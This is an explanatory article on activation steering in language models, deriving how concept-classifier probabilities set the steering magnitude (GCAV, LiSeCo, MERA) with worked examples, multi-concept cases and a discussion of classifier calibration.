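# Choosing steering magnitude and intervention layers from concept classifier probabilities

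## Concept classifiers, steering and the question of how far to push

Activation steering controls what a language model writes by adding a vector to the numbers inside the model while it runs. It doesn't change the model's weights, so it takes little compute and is easy to switch off. Researchers have used it to make models less toxic or more truthful, to change their tone, and to keep them on topic. Deciding how large the vector should be is difficult. One family of methods sets its size using a classifier, a small statistical model that estimates from the language model's internal numbers how likely it is that a concept, such as toxicity, is present. These methods change the numbers just enough for the classifier to give a probability chosen in advance, often only in the parts of the model where the classifier is accurate.

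### Layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta used in many steering experiments, has 32 of them. Within each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector on its own. Both steps add their result to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running sum. Its value after a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. After the last layer, the model rescales the activation and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. It then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

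This additive design is convenient for steering. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) shows that a vector added at layer 15, for example, changes the activations that later layers compute with and also remains a term in the final sum.

Steering also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that moving an activation one way strengthens the concept and moving it the other way weakens it. The hypothesis is true often enough to be useful, but there are exceptions. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found refusal spans a cone of several dimensions rather than a single line.

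### Training a concept classifier

Researchers start with contrasting examples to find the direction for a concept. In *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used around 100 pairs of prompts per concept. For toxicity, one prompt in each pair asks for toxic text and the other for harmless text. For a topic such as "child", questions about children are paired with questions about adults. They ran every prompt through the model and stored the activations at each layer, labeled 1 if the concept was present and 0 if it was absent. Because the model does not always produce toxic text when asked, they also built a second version of the training set with only the prompts whose responses matched their labels.

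A prompt of twenty tokens has twenty activations at each layer, but the classifier needs one per example. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the last token's activation to summarize the whole text, because attention lets that token draw on everything before it. Other researchers average the activations over the tokens of a response.

The classifier itself is usually logistic regression. For an activation h it computes

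P(h) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

Here w is a vector of weights with the same length as h, and b is a single number. The raw score w·h + b is the logit. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives about 0.12. Training picks the w and b whose probabilities best fit the labels, separately at each layer. A 32-layer model therefore has 32 classifiers for one concept.

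With thousands of dimensions and perhaps a few hundred examples, a classifier can often separate its training data perfectly without having learned much. The more useful measure is therefore classifier accuracy, the share of held-out examples that it labels correctly. Gao and colleagues set aside about a fifth of their data for this test. On the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, their classifiers reached about 93 percent for sarcasm at the best layer, and 77 percent for hate speech. When separation is perfect, the weights can also grow without limit while the fit keeps improving, so Gao and colleagues add a penalty on large weights. The penalty also affects how steeply the probability climbs as an activation moves, so two classifiers with the same accuracy can give different probabilities for the same activation.

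The activations with a probability of exactly 0.5 form a flat boundary, and w is perpendicular to it. Dividing w by its length gives the concept activation vector, v = w/‖w‖. A step along v raises the logit more than a step of the same length in any other direction.

The idea comes from image recognition. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested whether a network's "zebra" score depended on stripes. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the network's activations for striped pictures from those for random pictures, took the vector perpendicular to its boundary, and calculated whether an infinitely small step along that vector would raise the zebra score. They warned that the procedure always returns a vector, even for a "concept" made up of randomly chosen pictures, and this problem carries over to language models. To guard against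 it, they repeated the training, typically 500 times, and kept only concepts with consistent results.

Kim and colleagues used the step to explain a network and did not address its length. Steering requires a step of finite length, which someone has to choose.

### One coefficient for every input

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv. The direction v can be a concept activation vector, but in the literature it is more often a difference of means, which is the average activation of examples with the concept minus the average of those without it. The simplest practice is to use the same coefficient α for every input.

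Zhang and colleagues object that a single preset weight will tend to push mild prompts too hard or vicious ones too little, because a mild prompt needs little or no push away from toxicity and a vicious one needs a lot. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, call these failures oversteering and understeering. Understeering leaves the model's behavior mostly unchanged, while oversteering changes it in unwanted ways and, in the worst case, makes its text incoherent.

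Taimeskhanov and colleagues give a mathematical account of why it falls apart. Because the model rescales the activation before computing its final scores, a very large αv swamps everything else, and the scores approach those that v alone would produce. At that point the output no longer depends on the prompt. Near zero the damage is gentler. In a simplified model, the rise in cross-entropy (the average surprise at the true next token) is approximately

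ΔCE ≈ ½ · V · α²,

where V measures how unevenly steering favours some likely next tokens over others. Halving a small push cuts the damage to about a quarter, which is a decent argument for never pushing further than necessary. They also prove that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls as α grows, and that the peak sits in a different place for different contexts. This speaks for choosing α prompt by prompt. The proofs assume perfect training and contexts that contain only one concept each, but tests on eleven real models showed the same peaks and the same U-shaped cost around zero.

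*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger dataset of generated text. It steered three small models toward 150 concepts on 50 prompts and used a judge model to label 1.4 million outputs as understeered, successful or oversteered. As α grew, understeering fell steadily and oversteering rose steadily, while the success rate climbed and then dropped. For some concepts, outputs went from understeered to oversteered within a small range of α. Prompts also made a difference, but a smaller one than concepts did. This somewhat weakens the case for setting the magnitude separately for each input, because if most of the variation lies between concepts, tuning one coefficient per concept should already capture a good part of the benefit.

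The same data show that a coefficient means little on its own. On two of the three models, vectors made from classifier weights needed an α roughly 20 times as large as difference-of-means vectors did for a similar effect. On the third model, the classifier vectors needed an α less than a twentieth of that on the other two. Some of this variation is probably due to vector length, which Fan and colleagues did not standardise. Still, coefficients do not transfer between models, so *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) gives each model its own grid of values to try.

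People usually find the coefficient by trying values. Hundia and colleagues describe a full search over 22 layers and 5 coefficients, which makes 110 steered runs for each behaviour on each model. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), a project that steers prose between calm and storm, generated 4,480 passages to test 224 combinations of layer and strength. Other searches test fewer settings. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) starts with whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5 at two layers, then moves in steps of 0.1 around the best setting, and rejects any setting whose average coherence score falls below 75.

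Even a careful search can fail, because the tested values may not include a good one. *Model vs. User* (2026) tried three coefficients on Llama models, with effects ranging from almost none to degraded text. On a Qwen model, even the lowest of three degraded the text in some conditions. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) searches separately for each input, but this requires generating more text for every value tried.

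### The Eiffel Tower Llama

A small experiment shows the problem at the level of single prompts. In May 2024, Anthropic put *Golden Gate Claude* online for 24 hours, a demonstration in which its model Claude brought up the Golden Gate Bridge at every opportunity. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to get the same effect with the Eiffel Tower and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Louapre took the direction from a sparse autoencoder rather than a concept classifier. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to break activations down into a large dictionary of directions, called features. Louapre added the Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15.

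When asked "Who are you?", the model with a coefficient of 8 answered that it was a large metal structure, and with 11 it produced repetitive gibberish. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11, so neither value worked for both prompts.

Louapre then tried a range of coefficients on 50 prompts. Low values left the answers unchanged, and high values reduced them to strings of repeated letters. The useful range was narrow, near half the typical length of an activation at that layer. Even in that range, results were middling. On 400 further prompts, a judge model's average scores out of 2 were 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Telling the unsteered model to mention the tower did better on all three. This is one concept in one model, with a large spread between prompts, so half the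 typical length is a rough guide at best.

Louapre also tried setting the feature's activation to a fixed level instead of adding the same amount every time, so the size of the step depended on the starting point. The tower then appeared more often, and the other scores did not get worse. Louapre reports that *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite on Google's Gemma models, so the advantage may not be general.

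### What there is to choose, and what to judge

Zhang and colleagues also fix the end point instead of the distance, but they define the end point as a target probability from a classifier. Their minimal-change rule moves an activation only as far as needed to reach that probability, and leaves it alone if it already meets the target. A short formula gives the distance, so the method doesn't require generating trial texts for each input. The classifier can inform both of the choices involved in steering. Its probability sets how far to move the activations, and its accuracy at each layer suggests which layers to steer.

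The formula guarantees the classifier's score after the change, at the layer where it is applied. But that score describes an activation, and people care about the model's behaviour, such as whether its output is less toxic. Wu and colleagues show that a classifier can detect a concept well and still steer poorly. In their benchmark, linear classifiers were nearly the best of twelve methods at detecting concepts. Given one text with the concept and one without, they ranked the pair correctly about 94 percent of the time. When the same kind of classifiers were used as steering directions, they scored 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.239 for difference of means and 0.894 for prompting the model. The scores for steering directions use the best of 14 fixed coefficients for each concept, so they are evidence against the classifier's direction more than against any rule for choosing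 how far to move along it. They are still a reason not to treat a good classifier score as proof that behaviour has changed.

Text quality needs a separate check. One common measure is perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, although text that repeats one phrase over and over can also score low. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) lists higher perplexity and repetition among the symptoms of steering too strongly. The other common measure is a score from a judge model, a language model that grades outputs against written criteria. The judge in *AxBench* gives 0, 1 or 2 each for concept presence, instruction following and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. Judges can be fairly reliable. Fan and colleagues compared their judge's labels with those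 of human annotators on 600 outputs and found agreement of 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Zhang and colleagues found that a method can score well on toxicity while producing poor text. When the base Llama 2 7B model was given highly toxic prompts, a rival method that alters token probabilities instead of activations achieved the lowest toxicity. However, its replies were often things like "What?" and "Me too", and its perplexity was about 174, compared with 6 for the unmodified model.

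## The smallest change that reaches a target probability

Taimeskhanov and colleagues call the choice of steering strength "largely heuristic" and leave rules that adapt to each prompt to future work. A trained concept classifier provides one such rule, because a little algebra gives the distance from any activation to any target probability.

Suppose a toxicity classifier gives an activation a probability of 0.73, and the target is 0.1 or less. Countless changes to the activation would bring the probability down that far. The minimal-change rule picks the shortest of them. For an activation h, the task is to find the change d that solves

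minimise ‖d‖ subject to P(h + d) ≤ p0,

where p0 is the target probability and ‖d‖ is the ordinary length of d, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. To strengthen a concept instead of weakening it, replace ≤ with ≥.

Preferring short changes assumes that the less an activation moves, the more the output should resemble what the model would have written anyway. On this assumption, *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) uses closeness to the original activation as a stand-in for text quality. This fits the earlier result that damage grows with the square of a push's length when the push is small. The stand-in is imperfect because ‖d‖ treats every direction alike, while two changes of equal length can do very different amounts of harm.

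### Deriving the step

The constraint looks awkward because the sigmoid is curved. But the sigmoid always rises, so keeping the probability at or below p0 is the same as keeping the logit at or below

logit(p0) = ln(p0 / (1 − p0)).

For a target of 0.1 this is ln(1/9), or about −2.20.

The logit is linear in the activation. Write g for its current value, w·h + b. After the change it becomes g + w·d, so the constraint turns into

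w·d ≤ logit(p0) − g.

If g is already at or below logit(p0), then d = 0 satisfies the constraint and is the smallest change. Otherwise d must lower the logit by at least g − logit(p0).

How short can such a d be? The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the answer. It states that w·d can never exceed ‖w‖ · ‖d‖ in size, and that it reaches this limit only when d is parallel to w. So d must have a length of at least

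(g − logit(p0)) / ‖w‖,

and the only change that short points straight against w. There is also a way to see this without the inequality. Split any change into a part along w and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles adds length but leaves the logit where it was, so the shortest change has none of it.

The steered activation is therefore h + αv, where v = w/‖w‖ is the concept activation vector and

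α = (logit(p0) − w·h − b) / ‖w‖ if P(h) > p0, and α = 0 otherwise.

When the aim is to strengthen the concept, the fraction stays the same and the condition flips to P(h) < p0. Gao and colleagues fold each condition into a single line:

- to weaken a concept, α = min(0, (logit(p0) − g) / ‖w‖)
- to strengthen a concept, α = max(0, (logit(p0) − g) / ‖w‖)

Every activation that the rule moves ends up with a probability of exactly p0. This leaves no safety margin, so anyone who wants one has to include it when choosing p0.

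Gao and colleagues train their classifiers on standardised activations, subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The resulting weights apply to the rescaled coordinates, so before steering, Gao and colleagues divide each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation and correct b to match. Without this conversion, both the direction and the distance would be wrong. With it, the formula gives the shortest step in the original activations, which is generally not the shortest step in the rescaled coordinates.

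### A worked example

Real activations have thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a classifier has w = (3, 4) and b = −2, and the target probability is at most 0.1. The length of w is 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8).

The activation (2, 1) has a logit of 3·2 + 4·1 − 2 = 8, which is a probability of 0.9997. The rule gives

α = (−2.20 − 8) / 5 = −2.04.

Moving by −2.04 along v subtracts about (1.22, 1.63), giving (0.78, −0.63). The logit there is −2.20, up to rounding, so the probability is 0.1.

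The table compares the rule with a fixed coefficient of −1 for this activation and two others.

| Activation | Logit | Probability | α under the rule | Probability after the rule | Probability after a fixed −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 8 | 0.9997 | −2.04 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.73 | −0.64 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| (0, −0.5) | −4 | 0.018 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.0001 |

A fixed coefficient of −1 lowers every logit by 5. This is far too little for (2, 1), where the probability is still 0.95 after the change. For (1, 0), it is more than 1.5 times the reduction needed. The fixed coefficient also moves (0, −0.5), which needed no change.

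A larger fixed coefficient would fix the understeering but push the other two activations further past the target. At −2.04, all three meet the target, but the logit of (1, 0) falls to −9.2 and that of (0, −0.5) to −14.2. The rule meets the target for all three with an average movement of 0.89, which is smaller than the fixed coefficient of −1 that failed on one of them. How much the rule reduces movement in practice depends on how widely the logits of real prompts vary.

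Without the condition in the rule, the fraction for (0, −0.5) would be (−2.20 + 4) / 5 = +0.36. A method meant to remove toxicity would then push a harmless activation toward toxicity until its predicted probability of toxicity rose to 0.1.

The smallest change that reaches the target can still be large. The rule has no upper limit, so an activation far from the target gets a long step even if that step ruins the text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength at which the output hasn't yet visibly degenerated, then searching below it for the setting that brings out the concept most while keeping cross-entropy within a set threshold. That largest strength could also cap the minimal-change rule, but the rule would then no longer guarantee the target probability for activations to which the classifier assigns the highest concept probability. With a cap of 1.5, the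 activation (2, 1) would stop at a logit of 0.5, a probability of 0.62.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the calculated steering magnitude against toxicity for real prompts. More toxic prompts tended to get larger magnitudes, but they claim only "a certain positive correlation". For a given classifier and target, the magnitude depends only on the logit, so the scatter must arise because the logit follows a prompt's measured toxicity only loosely.

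### GCAV and LiSeCo

In GCAV (Generation with Concept Activation Vector), Zhang and colleagues restrict the change to multiples of v and look for the coefficient with the smallest absolute value. Cheng and Amo Alonso allow a change in any direction and find the direction w as part of the solution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the two problems have the same answer, so fixing the direction in advance does not make GCAV's change any longer.

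The formulas look different on the page. Cheng and Amo Alonso write the step as

d = ((logit(p0) − w·h) / ‖w‖²) · w.

They divide by ‖w‖ twice because they multiply by w instead of v. One division scales w to length one, and the other converts a gap in logits into a distance. The only other difference from GCAV's step is that their classifier has no b, so its 50 percent boundary must pass through the origin.

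LiSeCo is more general because it allows a range with a lower and an upper bound. The step lowers a score above the range to the upper bound and raises a score below it to the lower bound. If the score is already in the range, the activation doesn't change. With a range from 0.1 to 0.3 in the worked example, (2, 1) moves by −1.77 and (1, 0) by −0.37, both to a probability of 0.3. The activation (0, −0.5) now moves by +0.36 to a probability of 0.1, and this upward push is deliberate. Such a range would suit, for example, someone who wants text to be slightly formal but never stiff.

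The same solution works for any score that is a strictly increasing function of w·h, not just a probability, because one can invert the function and work with w·h directly. For the sigmoid, that inverse is the logit.

Cheng and Amo Alonso derive this formula from optimal control, the branch of mathematics concerned with guiding a system along a path while minimizing some quantity, such as a spacecraft's fuel use. In LiSeCo, the path is the sequence of activations from layer to layer. The full problem is to choose the changes at all intervention layers together, minimizing the sum of their squared lengths while keeping each layer's score in range.

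In the full problem, the layers depend on each other, because a change at layer 10 alters the activation that arrives at layer 11. The textbook method of working backward from the last layer can't give an exact solution because a language model's layers are too nonlinear, and even an approximate solution would require computing gradients during every pass through the model. Cheng and Amo Alonso therefore ignore the link between layers and solve for each layer on its own, using whatever activation arrives there.

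This simplification keeps the guarantee, since each step still puts its own layer's score inside the range, but the total change may no longer be the smallest possible. A slightly longer push at one layer might make the pushes at the next five unnecessary, and a layer-by-layer calculation does not account for this. Cheng and Amo Alonso reply that the global optimum was unattainable anyway, and that they minimize the size of the change only to keep the steered model similar to the original. That is a fair defence of the method, but "minimal" then describes each step and not the whole intervention.

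They also checked that the calculated steps produce the target probabilities. They tested target ranges 0.02 wide, centred on values from 0.01 to 0.99, for toxicity, sentiment and English versus Spanish, on three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In every case, the classifier's scores after the change fell inside the range. This follows from the derivation, so a score outside the range would have indicated a bug.

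### MERA and predicted error

Hedström and colleagues apply the same rule to a model's predicted error. Their method, MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention), steers the model away from mistakes. They use questions with a known answer and a short list of valid labels, such as "spam" and "ham" for text messages. The error on a question is one minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct label, counting only the valid labels. They then train a linear regression to predict this error from an activation.

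The prediction is simply w·h, with no sigmoid and no b. Writing τ for the highest acceptable predicted error, the step is

d = ((τ − w·h) / ‖w‖²) · w if w·h > τ, and d = 0 otherwise.

If the predicted error is 0.7, τ is 0.3 and w has length 0.5, the activation moves by (0.7 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.8. The threshold τ corresponds to the target probability, and Hedström and colleagues choose it by testing candidate values on held-out questions.

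MERA uses a linear regression with no sigmoid, so equal reductions in predicted error take steps of equal length. With a logistic classifier, going from a probability of 0.99 to 0.90 lowers the logit by 2.40, while going from 0.90 to 0.50 lowers it by only 2.20. A logistic rule therefore moves activations a long way at the extremes for a small change in probability. However, a linear regression can predict an error above 1 or below 0.

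More fundamentally, "being wrong" may not have a direction. Toxicity is one recognisable concept, but a model can be wrong about a text message and a law exam for unrelated reasons. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that this could make errors harder to steer than an ordinary concept.

Readers who want to implement MERA should use the formula above, which is equation 6 in the preprint. The two compact versions that follow it appear to contain slips. Equation 7 writes the step as λw, with

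λ = max(0, (τ − w·h) / ‖w‖²).

When the predicted error is above the threshold, this fraction is negative, so the maximum is zero and there is no step. When the predicted error is below the threshold, the fraction is positive and the step raises the error. Replacing max with min corrects the sign and gives the form that Gao and colleagues use to remove a concept.

Equation 8 adapts the formula to a predictor with a sigmoid. It has the same sign problem, and it also subtracts the predicted probability, instead of the logit w·h, from logit(τ). If only the sign were corrected, every activation in the worked example would move by between 0.44 and 0.64 for a target of 0.1, because a probability always lies between 0 and 1. The method would then be close to a fixed coefficient again. The activation (2, 1) would end at a probability of 0.99, and (0, −0.5) would move although it already meets the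 target.

These are probably errors in the notation, not the method. The text around the formulas describes adjustments that grow with the predicted error and are zero below the threshold, which matches equation 6.

### Steering in another direction

The classifier can set the distance without also supplying the direction. This is useful because, as Wu and colleagues found in *AxBench*, classifier weights tend to steer worse than a difference of means. Let u be any other direction, scaled to length one. A step of αu changes the logit by α(w·u), so the coefficient that reaches the target is

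α = (logit(p0) − w·h − b) / (w·u),

again with α = 0 if the activation already meets the target. When u equals v, the denominator is ‖w‖ and the original formula returns.

Any other direction takes a longer step. Its length is the shortest distance divided by the absolute value of the cosine between u and w. In the worked example, bringing (2, 1) down to 0.1 takes 2.04 along v, 2.55 along the second coordinate and 3.40 along the first. A step with a cosine of 0.1 is ten times the minimum length, and the length grows without limit as the cosine approaches zero. At zero, no step along u changes the classifier's output. A negative cosine only flips the sign of α.

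A difference of means may have more effect on what the model writes per unit of distance, but if it lies at a wide angle to w, the formula will give very large steps, which risk oversteering. Checking its cosine with w first takes little compute and would identify the worst cases.

Hedström and colleagues test a variant of MERA that replaces w with the difference between the average activations of high-error and low-error examples. If this difference replaces w throughout the formula, as their description suggests, then it also defines the score, and the threshold applies to how far the activation extends along the difference of means rather than to a predicted error. This rule is legitimate, but its threshold no longer has a plain meaning and depends entirely on tuning.

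### Classifiers that are not linear

The smallest change has a one-line formula because the logit is linear in the activation. A small neural network might detect a concept more accurately, but its boundary is curved, and the smallest change that reaches a curved boundary rarely has a formula. Hedström and colleagues outline some workarounds, but their experiments use only linear predictors.

The simplest approach is to treat the network as linear near the current activation. One computes the gradient of its output there, the direction in which the output rises fastest, and uses it in place of w. The step then reaches the target only approximately, and how close it gets depends heavily on where the activation starts.

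In the worked example, applying this approximation to the probability instead of the logit gives −0.64 for (1, 0), where the sigmoid is steep, which is correct to two decimals. For (2, 1), where the sigmoid is almost flat, it gives −537 instead of −2.04, so the activation with the strongest trace of the concept would be pushed more than 250 times too far. With a neural network classifier, it is therefore safer to approximate the raw score before the sigmoid, though that score can also have flat regions.

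The alternative is to search for d numerically. Hedström and colleagues suggest, among other options, replacing the hard limit with a penalty and minimising

‖d‖² + ζ · max(0, P(h + d) − p0)²,

where a larger ζ enforces the target more strictly. An optimiser has to repeat this search for every activation. At that point the rule has lost one of its main attractions, which is that it costs next to nothing to compute.

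### Several concepts at once

Someone might want text that is formal, positive and about sports. Calculating a push for each concept separately and adding them all to the activation works only if the concept activation vectors are at right angles to each other. Otherwise, a push for one concept also changes the logits of the others.

Suppose the weight vectors for two concepts, A and B, each have length one and the cosine between them is 0.5. An activation starts with both logits at zero, so both probabilities are 0.5. The aim is to raise A's logit to at least +1 (a probability of at least 0.73) and lower B's to at most −1 (a probability of at most 0.27).

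If we calculate the pushes separately, they are 1 along A's vector and −1 along B's. But the push along B's vector also lowers A's logit by 0.5, and the push along A's vector raises B's by 0.5. The logits end at +0.5 and −0.5, so the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, and both miss their targets.

To hit them, the two coefficients have to satisfy two equations together:

α_A + 0.5·α_B = 1

0.5·α_A + α_B = −1

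The solution is α_A = 2 and α_B = −2. Each push is twice as large as before because it must offset the other's interference.

Interference can also reduce the size of the pushes needed. If both target logits were +1, separate pushes of 1 each would overshoot to 1.5, while solving for both jointly gives pushes of only 0.67 each.

Steering toward one concept can also break a limit on another that the activation satisfied at the start. Suppose B's logit starts at −0.2 and only has to stay at or below zero. If the pushes are calculated separately, B gets none, and a push of 1 for A raises B's logit to +0.3, over the limit. Calculating them together gives pushes of 1.2 for A and −0.4 for B, which bring A's logit to +1 and B's to exactly zero. Someone weakening toxicity and adding informality could have this problem if informal text scores as slightly more toxic.

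GCAV handles all of these cases with one optimisation problem, which minimises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, subject to a probability target for every concept. The problem is small because it has one unknown per concept, and well behaved because each target becomes a linear constraint on the logits. Zhang and colleagues solve it with SLSQP, a standard method for constrained optimisation in the SciPy library. LiSeCo doesn't cover joint constraints, which Cheng and Amo Alonso leave for later work.

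The sum of the coefficients' absolute values can differ from the distance the activation moves. In the example with pushes of 2 and −2, the absolute values add up to 4, but the pushes partly cancel and the activation moves by only 2. Minimising either quantity gives the same answer for two concepts like these, but the answers can differ for three or more, so GCAV's joint version may not find the smallest movement in those cases.

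Joint targets also require a larger change when the concepts are similar. With the same targets of +1 and −1 but a cosine of 0.9, the coefficients rise from 2 to 10 and the distance from 2 to about 4.5. If the two vectors were identical, no solution would exist, since one logit can't go both up and down. For any cosine below 1, the calculation will return a solution, even one large enough to wreck the text. A joint solver therefore needs a cap or a warning even more than the single-concept rule does.

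### GCAV's three-concept experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested joint control on Llama 2 7B Chat, steering its text toward positive sentiment, a formal style and the topic of sports. The set-up resembled their sentiment task, in which the model continues the opening of a negative film review. Classifiers that play no part in the steering scored the output. One, trained on Twitter posts, measured how much the text was about sports, and another classified it as formal or informal.

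They then gradually raised the control strength for sports and held the other two fixed. With GCAV, the text became more and more about sports, while formality and positive sentiment stayed fairly stable and even improved slightly. They suspect that the change of topic caused the improvement, because the text became less negative and a little more formal as it moved from a casual, hostile film review toward a discussion of sports. If so, even a joint solution doesn't keep concepts fully separate in the output, because it controls the logits only at the layers where it acts, and a text's topic also affects its tone.

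For comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran ActAdd, an earlier method that takes its direction from a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "love" and "hate", and adds it with a fixed coefficient. Raising the coefficient for sports hardly changed how much the text was about sports. Formality and sentiment, which were meant to stay constant, varied considerably. They attribute this to interaction between the added vectors, as one would expect from the two-concept arithmetic.

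Unlike ActAdd, GCAV gets its directions from trained classifiers, adapts the magnitude to each input, and solves for the three concepts jointly, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the joint solution. ActAdd's weak effect on the topic could just as easily come from a poor sports vector as from interference from the other two vectors. The experiment also covers only one model and one set of three concepts. A fairer test of the joint solution would keep GCAV's vectors and targets but calculate the three pushes separately, so that any difference in the text could only come from solving for them together.

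## What the target probability means and how to set it

The formulas so far take the target probability as given. This target sets the output of one classifier at one layer, so a target of 0.1 doesn't mean that one steered reply in ten will still be toxic. How far an activation must move to reach the target depends on the classifier's training.

### The same target at different distances

Suppose an activation lies s units past the classifier's boundary, on the side where the concept is present. Each unit along the concept activation vector changes the logit by ‖w‖, so the activation's logit is s·‖w‖. To weaken the concept, the minimal-change rule moves the activation by

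s + ln((1 − p0) / p0) / ‖w‖.

The s term moves the activation to the classifier's decision boundary, where the probability is 0.5. The fraction then moves it from the boundary to the target probability, and this second distance is shorter when the weight vector has a larger norm.

For a target probability of 0.0001, the logarithm is 9.21. An activation 2 units past the boundary then moves 11.2 units if w has length 1, but only 2.9 units if w has length 10. The two classifiers can still have the same boundary, concept activation vector and accuracy, because multiplying w and b by 10 doesn't change the sign of any logit.

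The table gives the distance for this activation with other weights and targets.

| Length of w | Probability before steering | Distance to 0.5 | Distance to 0.1 | Distance to 0.01 | Distance to 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 11.2 | 20.4 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 11.2 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

The length of w also affects which activations move. Suppose an activation is 1 unit from the boundary on the concept-free side. If w has length 1, the activation has a probability of 0.27, so a target of 0.1 moves it another 1.2 units away from the boundary. If w has length 10, the activation doesn't move because its probability is 0.00005, which is already below the target.

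A steering magnitude is large or small only relative to the normal spread of activations at the layer where it is applied. If one model's activations are ten times as large as another's, an equivalent classifier has weights a tenth as long.

### Why training may not settle the length of the weights

Logistic regression minimises a loss to which each training example adds ln(1 + e^(−m)). Here m is the logit for examples with the concept and the negated logit for examples without it, so m is positive when the classifier labels the example correctly. If the two classes overlap, any boundary leaves some examples on the wrong side. Lengthening the weight vector increases the loss on those examples, so the total loss is lowest at some finite length.

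If a boundary separates the classes perfectly, every m is positive and scaling up the weights always lowers the loss. An example with m = 3 adds 0.049 to the loss, and doubling the weights reduces that to 0.0025. The loss never reaches zero, so the weights can grow without limit unless there is a penalty on their size. As they grow, the fraction in the distance formula approaches zero, and the rule moves the activation almost exactly to the boundary. Targets of 0.1 and 0.0001 then move an activation by practically the same amount.

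When the data is separable, the length of the classifier's weights depends on when training stops. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyses gradient descent, the standard step-by-step training method, on such data. The weights keep getting longer without limit, while their direction settles on the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. In the paper's setting, stopping early gives well-calibrated probabilities, whereas running to convergence makes the loss on new data grow without bound. The paper also shows that early stopping resembles an explicit penalty on long weights. A software library's default iteration limit can therefore change the steering magnitude.

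The training data for concept classifiers are usually separable. Gao and colleagues checked the 28 layers of one model on six datasets and found a boundary that separated the training examples perfectly in 152 of 168 cases. The number of separable layers ranged from 22 for a dataset of factual statements to all 28 for sarcasm. They searched with a support vector machine, another kind of linear classifier, and treat the count as a diagnostic signal because the search did not always converge. Failure to converge could only make the count too low, since a boundary with no training errors proves that the data are separable.

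### Tuning for accuracy

Gao and colleagues discourage large weights with a ridge penalty, which adds λ/2 · ‖w‖² to the average loss. Their training method, RAPTOR, tries 100 values of λ spread over six orders of magnitude, from largest to smallest, and keeps the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set. If several values tie, it keeps the largest. It then retrains on the training and validation data together, with λ adjusted for the larger sample.

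The search improves accuracy. Across six models and six datasets, RAPTOR's classifiers labelled 86.6 percent of test examples correctly at the layer with the best validation accuracy, compared with 83.6 percent for the same classifier with a preset penalty.

Accuracy depends only on the classifier's decision boundary, which doesn't change if the weights and bias are all multiplied by 10. The search therefore chooses λ for the boundary it produces, and the length of the weights is a by-product. If a weak penalty and one a hundred times stronger give equally accurate classifiers, RAPTOR picks the stronger one, which makes the weights shorter, so reaching the same target probability requires longer steps. This tie-break is sensible for detecting concepts, but it wasn't chosen with steering magnitude in mind.

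### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies. Of all the texts it scores at 0.9, nine in ten should contain the concept. In *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022) define the calibration error at a probability p as

Δ = p − (the true frequency among cases scored at p).

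If 75 percent of the texts scored at 0.9 are toxic, Δ is 0.15 and the classifier is overconfident. If 97 percent are toxic, Δ is −0.07 and the classifier is underconfident.

Clarté and colleagues worked out how well calibrated logistic regression is on idealised data where the number of examples is comparable to the number of dimensions, as it often is for concept classifiers. A weak ridge penalty makes the classifier overconfident, so steering steps are too short for the stated probability. A strong penalty makes it underconfident, so the steps are too long.

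The penalty that gives the most accurate classifier may not give the best calibrated one. *Think before you shrink* (2023) simulated small datasets and chose the ridge penalty by cross-validated prediction error. The resulting classifiers predicted well, but their calibration slope was far below the ideal value of 1. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits a classifier's loss into calibration error and refinement error, which is the loss that would remain after perfect recalibration. It recommends minimizing refinement error first, then calibrating the classifier.

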